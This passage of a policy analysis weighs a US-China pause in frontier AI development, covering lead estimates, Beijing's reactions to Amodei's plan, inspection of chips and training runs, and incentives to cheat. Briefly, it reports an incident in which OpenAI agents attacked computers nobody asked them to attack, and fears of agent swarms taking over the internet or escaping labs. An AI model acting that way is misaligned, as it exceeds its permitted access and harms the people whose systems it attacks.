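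That is a loss of three to six days from a lead of one to two years. The result hardly depends on the size of the lead, because a sevenfold lead would fall only to about 6.9-fold. It depends much more on the assumption that rules raise costs but don't cause delays. If a rule delayed every new model by a month, and a company that made two models a year could do nothing useful while it waited, the company would lose two months a year. A six-month lead would then be gone in three years.

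Many small rules could also shrink the lead. Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate of a rule's cost is wrong by a factor of ten and that there will be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% to costs would multiply them by 2.6, and the tenfold lead would shrink to 3.9-fold. The lead in time would shrink by about 40%, or five to ten months.

Alexander's calculation therefore applies to disclosure and testing rules, but has little bearing on the pacing proposals of 2026. AI Futures Project's floors would cut the compute for making models more capable by 80% to 90%, not 1%. His comparison with chip sales is still useful. He cites an IFP projection for 2026 in which the United States would add ten times as much compute as China with smuggling at its usual rate, but only 1.7 times as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips. Those sales would have reduced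 the US lead far more than any safety law then under discussion. Some safety rules might even protect the lead, since secure data centres keep out spies and location checks make smuggling harder.

### When a short lead could decide the outcome

Recursive self-improvement could make the simple model badly wrong, because the model treats every month of lead as equally valuable. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, argues that with self-improving AI, a country that has fallen behind may find it "impossible for you to ever catch up" (Thiessen 2026, *The AI danger that matters most?*). Brose has an interest in the race because Anduril sells AI weapons to the American military, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

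Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which a more capable model does more research work, which raises total research effort and produces a still more capable model. Progress accelerates without new chips only if each turn of this loop yields more than the last. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes that moderately more likely.

If AI progress accelerates, a lead of the same number of months becomes a much larger gap in ability. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and that rate then starts doubling every six months. A three-month lead is worth about 3.5 points at the original rate and about 14 points a year later, when progress is four times as fast. A country that let its rival get three months ahead could soon face systems far more capable than its own.

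Self-improvement alone would not support Brose's claim that a lost lead is unrecoverable, because it depends on compute, and the United States has more. Parrack estimates that an American laboratory would do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart if their models were equally good. China could stay ahead only if its better models sped up its research by more than that. This seems unlikely if China leads by a month or two, but quite possible after six months of fast self-improvement. The danger therefore depends mostly on how long the United States keeps pausing after China has caught up.

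Some evidence already suggests that a month of lead represents more progress than it used to. OpenAI published the pretraining loss (log-perplexity) of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, and METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A follower still moving at the old rate would take three and a half years to cover what OpenAI now covers in six months.

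That overstates the change in what models can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period when most progress came from later stages of training. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI fixed two years of trouble with pretraining and then applied the research it had saved up. If so, the fast rate may not last. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR acknowledged in a later note that broader measures of capability don't show the same break.

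Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is a better guide. It finds that the best score on its index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. By that measure, a one-month lead is now almost twice as large a gap in capability as it was. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, argued in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each doubled their rate of progress once, at different times, probably by adopting the same kind of reinforcement learning. If so, Chinese laboratories could double theirs the same way, and a lead that looks larger in capability would not take correspondingly longer to close.

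### Noticing in time and restarting

A reversible pause works only if the United States can tell when China is catching up. METR's tests of public models suggest this is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A Chinese company could keep its best model private, and outsiders would learn of it months later or not at all. Partly for this reason, IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI development.

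Restarting takes time too. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. Engineers must also get the chips back from other work, and the government may have to change a law. If China needs 12 months to catch up and a new American model takes three, Washington has nine months to decide whether to restart. If it learns of Chinese progress three months late, its decision at month nine would rest on evidence from month six. In the earlier example of a leak, where China needed 7.5 months, the deadline would be 4.5 months. The leak happened after three months, so with the same delay Washington would learn of it after six months, too late to finish a new model before China caught up.

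Under compute floors the delay would be shorter, because research teams and training systems would still be running. A company could also prepare a large run during the pause and wait for permission to start it. That would make the American threat to resume more credible, but also make the pause easier to cheat on.

### How much protection racing gives

Racing protects the United States only if China can't steal the results. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, writes that the leading companies are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state and would probably need help. AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while quickly improving security could give the United States a larger lead than racing would when AI reaches superhuman levels.

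In a hypothetical example, the United States has a six-month lead, and there is a 50% chance that China steals the best American model and closes the gap completely. The expected lead is therefore three months. If the United States gives up two months of its lead to reduce the chance of theft to 10%, the expected lead rises to 3.6 months. If those two months of work only reduce the chance to 40%, the expected lead falls to 2.4 months, which is shorter than it would have been without the slowdown.

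Racing has other drawbacks that a comparison of speeds leaves out. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay, though nobody can say how much. A slowdown would improve security only if companies used the time to do the security work. Without that work, a pause would leave the best American model poorly guarded for longer and give China more time to steal it.

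## Whether China would join a pause, and what it could do under one

A joint pause would avoid most of these problems if China agreed to it and complied. The US government has not publicly offered one, so China has not had to accept or refuse. Chinese officials have repeatedly said that they want to discuss AI safety and that people must stay in control of the technology, but they have not said that China would slow down.

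### What Chinese officials and companies want from AI

Beijing's plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the government's 2017 AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative as efforts to bring AI into factories, health care, schools, scientific research and government services. Much of this work could continue under a halt to training more capable models, because existing models can already do a lot of it. China would therefore lose less from a pause than a country whose whole strategy was to build human-level AI first. That makes a pause easier for Beijing to accept, but doesn't give it much reason to ask for one. China's military and security agencies also want AI for attack and defence, and they may care more than factory owners do about having the most capable model.

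Several Chinese companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. DeepSeek has named AGI as its goal since it began, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu called it his company's main objective in 2025. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level programs that run models on chips. Liu expects AI to match him at this work within six months or a year. He carries on because he thinks other companies would build the same AI if he stopped, and writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

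On its own, this reasoning is encouraging for a joint pause, since someone who races only because others do should be willing to stop when they stop. But Liu Shengyu also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang found overwhelming support for the post in Chinese technology forums. Forum comments are a poor sample of opinion, and DeepSeek has not endorsed the post. Still, engineers who think this way would probably not trust an American promise to stop.

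China already has rules its government could build on. Since 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. These rules mostly concern political content and exempt models a company keeps for its own research, so a pause would need new ones. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

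Beijing could probably enforce a pause on its large companies if it wanted one. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. It is less clear whether Chinese leaders would want to stop the companies, and whether they would also stop any secret work for the army.

### Amodei's plan and Beijing's answer

The most detailed American proposal to involve China comes from a company, in Amodei's September essay. It asks developers to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they are safe, while training continues. One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

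His plan has three steps, though he doesn't insist on their order. The first is embedded evaluators, outsiders who get the same access as employees and check how a company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He notes that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support, probably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

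Amodei writes that pacing AI worldwide will require working with China, but he also asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He expects these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. His November essay likewise calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

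China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September, two days after the first essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and that all parties should work together. The remarks that ABC News quotes neither accept nor reject a slowdown. An editorial in the state-run Global Times was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

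On 9 September, China's commerce ministry issued a statement responding to American accusations about distillation. Some coverage presented it as a reply to Amodei, but his essay came out three days later. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Xinhua report in People's Daily, says the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in computing power. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions" about AI on equal terms.

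The ministry had said much the same in its Chinese-language statement of 27 July. It accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" for threatening sanctions over distillation, then asked for more dialogue on AI. It also argued that Chinese and American frontier models are very close and that some Chinese models already lead. So Beijing was linking safety talks to the treatment of its companies well before Amodei wrote his essay. Nor does it publicly accept that China is behind, which bears on whether it would bargain as the weaker side.

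### Is the plan about safety or about winning?

Chinese scholars see a conflict between the two parts of Amodei's plan. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiang Ligang points out that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, says that describing AI as decisive for national security makes an AI company look like "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value. The newspaper chose these experts and speaks for a government with its own stake, but some American critics agree with them.

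Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which Karpf considers the leader of the race. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their work because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by a company could lose their access, and many would hope for a much better-paid job there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the accounting fraud at Enron. If he is right, Beijing would have even less reason than the American public to trust evaluators who said Anthropic had slowed down.

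In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and doesn't define which capabilities count or how large a lead would be dangerous. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A country that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might try harder to catch up, steal more, or use its control over critical minerals.

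Amodei's commercial interest doesn't show that his warnings are wrong, and a slowdown would also hurt Anthropic in some ways. Even if his motives are good, his plan has a practical problem because it relies on Chinese leaders believing that the company that wants them to have fewer chips also wants to cooperate with them. Zhang argues that Chinese analysts tend to look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot, and underestimate how sincerely many Americans hold their views. Anthropic makes this harder to correct by saying in its policy paper that democracies "must lead" in AI, and by urging them not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

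### The autumn talks

President Xi visited Washington in late September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in November. Both governments published the agreement in nearly the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Most researchers use that term only for AI far beyond human ability, and a binding agreement would need a common definition.

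The channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers set up to prevent accidental war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could help if AI agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and began attacking computers in the other, but using it doesn't require either country to limit its AI development.

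In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Public reports do not make clear whether the November dialogue took place.

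In late 2026 Washington was at least as large an obstacle to a joint pause as Beijing. Trump had said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Xi's calls for cooperation are still only weak evidence that China would accept limits. He risks little by making them while Trump refuses to cooperate, and China, which is behind, would gain from anything that slowed the United States. A better test would be an American offer with specific limits on both countries.

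### Do chip controls help or hurt the chances of a deal?

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for a deal that binds both countries. China would have more reason to accept if it were short of chips, because without a deal it would fall further behind.

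This argument assumes Chinese leaders believe that the frontier matters, that they are losing, and that Washington would keep its side of the bargain. There is some evidence for the first two. Tencent's president said the November rule on remote access set back everyone in China, and the commerce ministry has complained about an American monopoly in computing power, which suggests it thinks computing power is important. But Beijing has also turned away hundreds of thousands of H200 chips, apparently to protect its own chip industry.

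China's interest in a pause also depends on how well its leaders expect Chinese chipmaking to do. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for strict enforcement of American export controls, the United States has 17 times as much compute in 2030 as Chinese companies can use if Chinese chipmaking does badly, and 5 times as much if it does well. Chinese leaders would want a deal soon if they expected the gap to grow to 17 times, but would do better to wait if they expected it to shrink to 5. Chinese officials are publicly confident about their chip industry. If they believe what they say, the controls give Washington less leverage than American estimates of the gap suggest.

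Another weakness in Amodei's version of the argument is that if the controls stay whatever China does, China can't get them lifted by agreeing to a deal. It would gain only slower American progress. Chinese leaders might still value that highly if they thought recursive self-improvement was about to give the United States a decisive advantage, but they would see little value in it if they thought, like many of the commenters Zhang read, that talk of such dangers was alarmist.

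The opposite view is that the controls make any American proposal for a pause look like a way to lock in American dominance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of AI became concern about China in particular, and then a policy of slowing China down. A Chinese official who accepts this history would expect a pause to serve the same purpose.

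Such an official would have some grounds for suspicion. If both countries froze their computing power at the level of late 2026, the United States would keep about seven times as much as Chinese companies can use. If they froze only their models, China would stay four to eight months behind.

Those who see the controls as an obstacle assume that Chinese leaders fear advanced AI enough to accept limits once they feel secure. If Chinese leaders don't, lifting the controls would give China more chips and no reason to pause. These critics also assume that lifting the controls would restore trust. That seems doubtful, because Washington has tightened and loosened the rules over several years and a future president could impose them again.

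On 19 November, the new American rule on remote access took effect and Xi asked Trump for cooperation on AI safety. This is a small piece of evidence that the controls don't prevent talks. They might still prevent a pause, which, unlike a hotline, would require China to give something up.

Two changes to the terms could make a deal easier for China to accept. The first is to replace a freeze with a common ceiling on model capability. If the ceiling were set at the level of the best American models, Chinese developers would be allowed to catch up before stopping. The United States would give up its lead in models but keep its lead in chips. The second is to offer China chips to rent through the cloud. Washington can't take back a chip it has let Nvidia sell, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes. The November rule already lets the Commerce Department license rentals case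 by case, so the department could make those licences depend on China's compliance.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors could not observe every input to AI equally well.

| Input | What they could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Output of the few factories that make advanced processors and memory | Chips diverted after they leave the factory |
| Existing chips | Large data centres, through satellite images and visits | Smuggled chips and small sites |
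| Electricity | Power lines and meters at known sites | A cluster that shares a factory's connection |
| Researchers | Where well-known people work and what they publish | Secret projects and informal advice |
| Algorithms | Very little | Almost any new idea |

New chips are the easiest to count because few factories can make them. SMIC and CXMT are essential for most Chinese AI chips, and TSMC makes the processors in most American ones. Chips already in use are harder to count. Estimates of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. Their owners have a good reason not to declare them, since doing so would expose their suppliers to American prosecution. A joint pause might therefore need an amnesty for smuggled chips.

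By a rough calculation, a country could do a training run the size of GPT-5's with a small share of its chips. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If a hidden site had 50,000 H100e, and each sustained 400 trillion operations per second (about 40% of an H100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers), the site would perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second and finish a run of that size in 38 days.

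Those 50,000 H100e are little more than 1% of the roughly 3.7 million inside China and about 0.1% of the 36 million in the United States. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone covers enough chips for 26 such sites. The site would need about 50 megawatts with Nvidia's Blackwell chips or 120 with Huawei's 910C. That is at most 0.01% of China's average electricity use, so national electricity statistics would not reveal the site. Its cooling equipment might, as it did at Huawei's much larger site at Horinger. A careful cheat could put the chips in an existing industrial building or spread them over several sites, which would be somewhat slower.

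A very large site would be much harder to hide. Matching Colossus 2, with its 1.1 million H100e, would take more than a gigawatt of power even with efficient chips. A joint pause could probably prevent secret training runs far larger than those of 2025, but not runs of about that size. The best public models of late 2026 are already much more capable than GPT-5, so a hidden run of that size would not undermine the pause by itself, though better algorithms could change that.

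If the compute needed for a given result kept falling to a third each year, the hidden site could do as much after two years as 450,000 H100e can today. If algorithms improved at half that speed, it could do as much as 150,000. A deal with a fixed limit on the size of training runs would get weaker every year, so the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit. They would also have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, without being able to see each other's best methods.

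Even at a declared site, inspectors would have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. Pretraining creates heavy data traffic between chips across the whole site, while chips that serve customers mostly communicate within small groups. Inspectors could remove or monitor the fast links between groups. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because most of the computing is a model attempting problems, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors might need to sample what the chips were computing and check it against the operator's records.

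Both countries would have security objections to inspections and monitoring. American companies would worry that inspectors might steal their methods or model weights. China is suspicious of monitoring built into American hardware, and its regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible back doors in the H20 chip. Inspectors from a neutral country might help, and so might sealed meters that report only how much a site computes and how its chips communicate. The two countries could also test the equipment together before either relied on it.

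IFP recommends starting that preparation before anyone agrees to a pause. It wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of fast-growing capabilities and to prepare verification measures, while countries with national AI institutes develop the technical tools. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. This order seems sensible because governments can develop meters and inspection methods before deciding whether to pause, and they could not develop them in a few weeks after a serious incident.

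People could provide some evidence that machines can't. A secret project would need experienced researchers, and there are few of them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. AI companies already keep much of their work secret, so an observer would learn less from silence today. Protected whistleblowers and interviews with staff would probably help more.

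### Which side would have more reason to cheat?

American debate about a joint pause is mostly about whether China would cheat. The United States would also have reasons to cheat, and it would have more chips to do it with. A tenth of the chips in American data centres would provide about as much compute as all the chips in China.

Suppose a country gains G if it cheats successfully, loses L if it is caught, and has a chance p of being caught. On average, it gains from cheating when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or when p is below G / (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating. If the loss is three times the gain, a chance of just over 25% is enough. The two governments could therefore make up for imperfect inspections with heavy penalties, such as an immediate end to chip rentals or mineral exports.

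The size of G depends on what leaders believe. A government has little to gain from secretly building an uncontrolled superhuman AI if it is convinced that one would be a disaster for everyone, but a great deal to gain if it is convinced that the winner takes everything. The second belief exists in both countries, and Trump's remark about winning is one example. Suspicion also works like a gain from cheating, because a country that expects its rival to cheat has more reason to cheat first.

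Under a pause, China would mainly be tempted to catch up with the United States in secret. It could do so with a modest hidden effort, particularly if it stole methods or weights, and then claim to have stayed within the rules. Its government controls the press and could silence employees more easily than the American government could. But Chinese companies are short of chips, so every chip moved to a secret project would be taken from other work that needs it.

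Competition with each other would tempt American companies to cheat as much as competition with China would. A company that secretly kept improving its models would be ahead of its domestic rivals when the pause ended, and it could describe the work as safety research or as making old models cheaper to run. American intelligence agencies might also want a secret programme in case China had one. Journalists, investors and departing employees make such work harder to hide in the United States, and outside researchers have much better data on American data centres than on Chinese ones. China would therefore probably detect American cheating more easily than the United States would detect Chinese cheating. But China would have more to fear from any cheating it missed, because the United States has many more chips.

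### What happens when the pause ends

If both countries kept building data centres during a joint pause, the idle chips could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended, as AI Futures Project fears. The table shows the estimated jump in AI progress, measured in months of normal progress, using the earlier growth rates of 2.5-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms.

| Length of pause | American compute at the end | Jump from new chips alone | Jump if algorithms also improve at half speed |
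|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 times as much | 5.5 months | 9 months |
| 2 years | 6.3 times as much | 11 months | 17 months |
| 3 years | 16 times as much | 16 months | 26 months |

These figures are probably too high for a long pause, because investors would buy fewer chips if companies couldn't train new models with them. They also leave out recursive self-improvement, which would make the jump larger if the new chips could run AI systems that do AI research as well as bigger training runs.

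Most of the chips would be American. The American lead in compute could double within a year, as in a unilateral pause, if construction continued and the new controls held. Chinese leaders might then see a joint pause as time for the United States to prepare to leave them behind. They would have good reason to demand a limit on new data centres, and American companies that had borrowed heavily to build them would resist.

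A freeze on construction would prevent the build-up but leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China, which China might also refuse. The two governments could instead let China keep building until it reached an agreed share of the American total. If the United States stopped and China's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in just over two years. It would need much longer if it had only chips from its own factories. The United States could therefore control the pace by deciding how many chips to sell or rent to China.

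The deal could also limit how fast developers restart. For example, it could allow each new training run to use no more than twice the compute of the last, with safety tests in between. A developer with 16 times as much compute as before the pause would need four rounds to use all of it. The inspectors would have to stay through all four, and each country would have to believe that the other was keeping to the limit.
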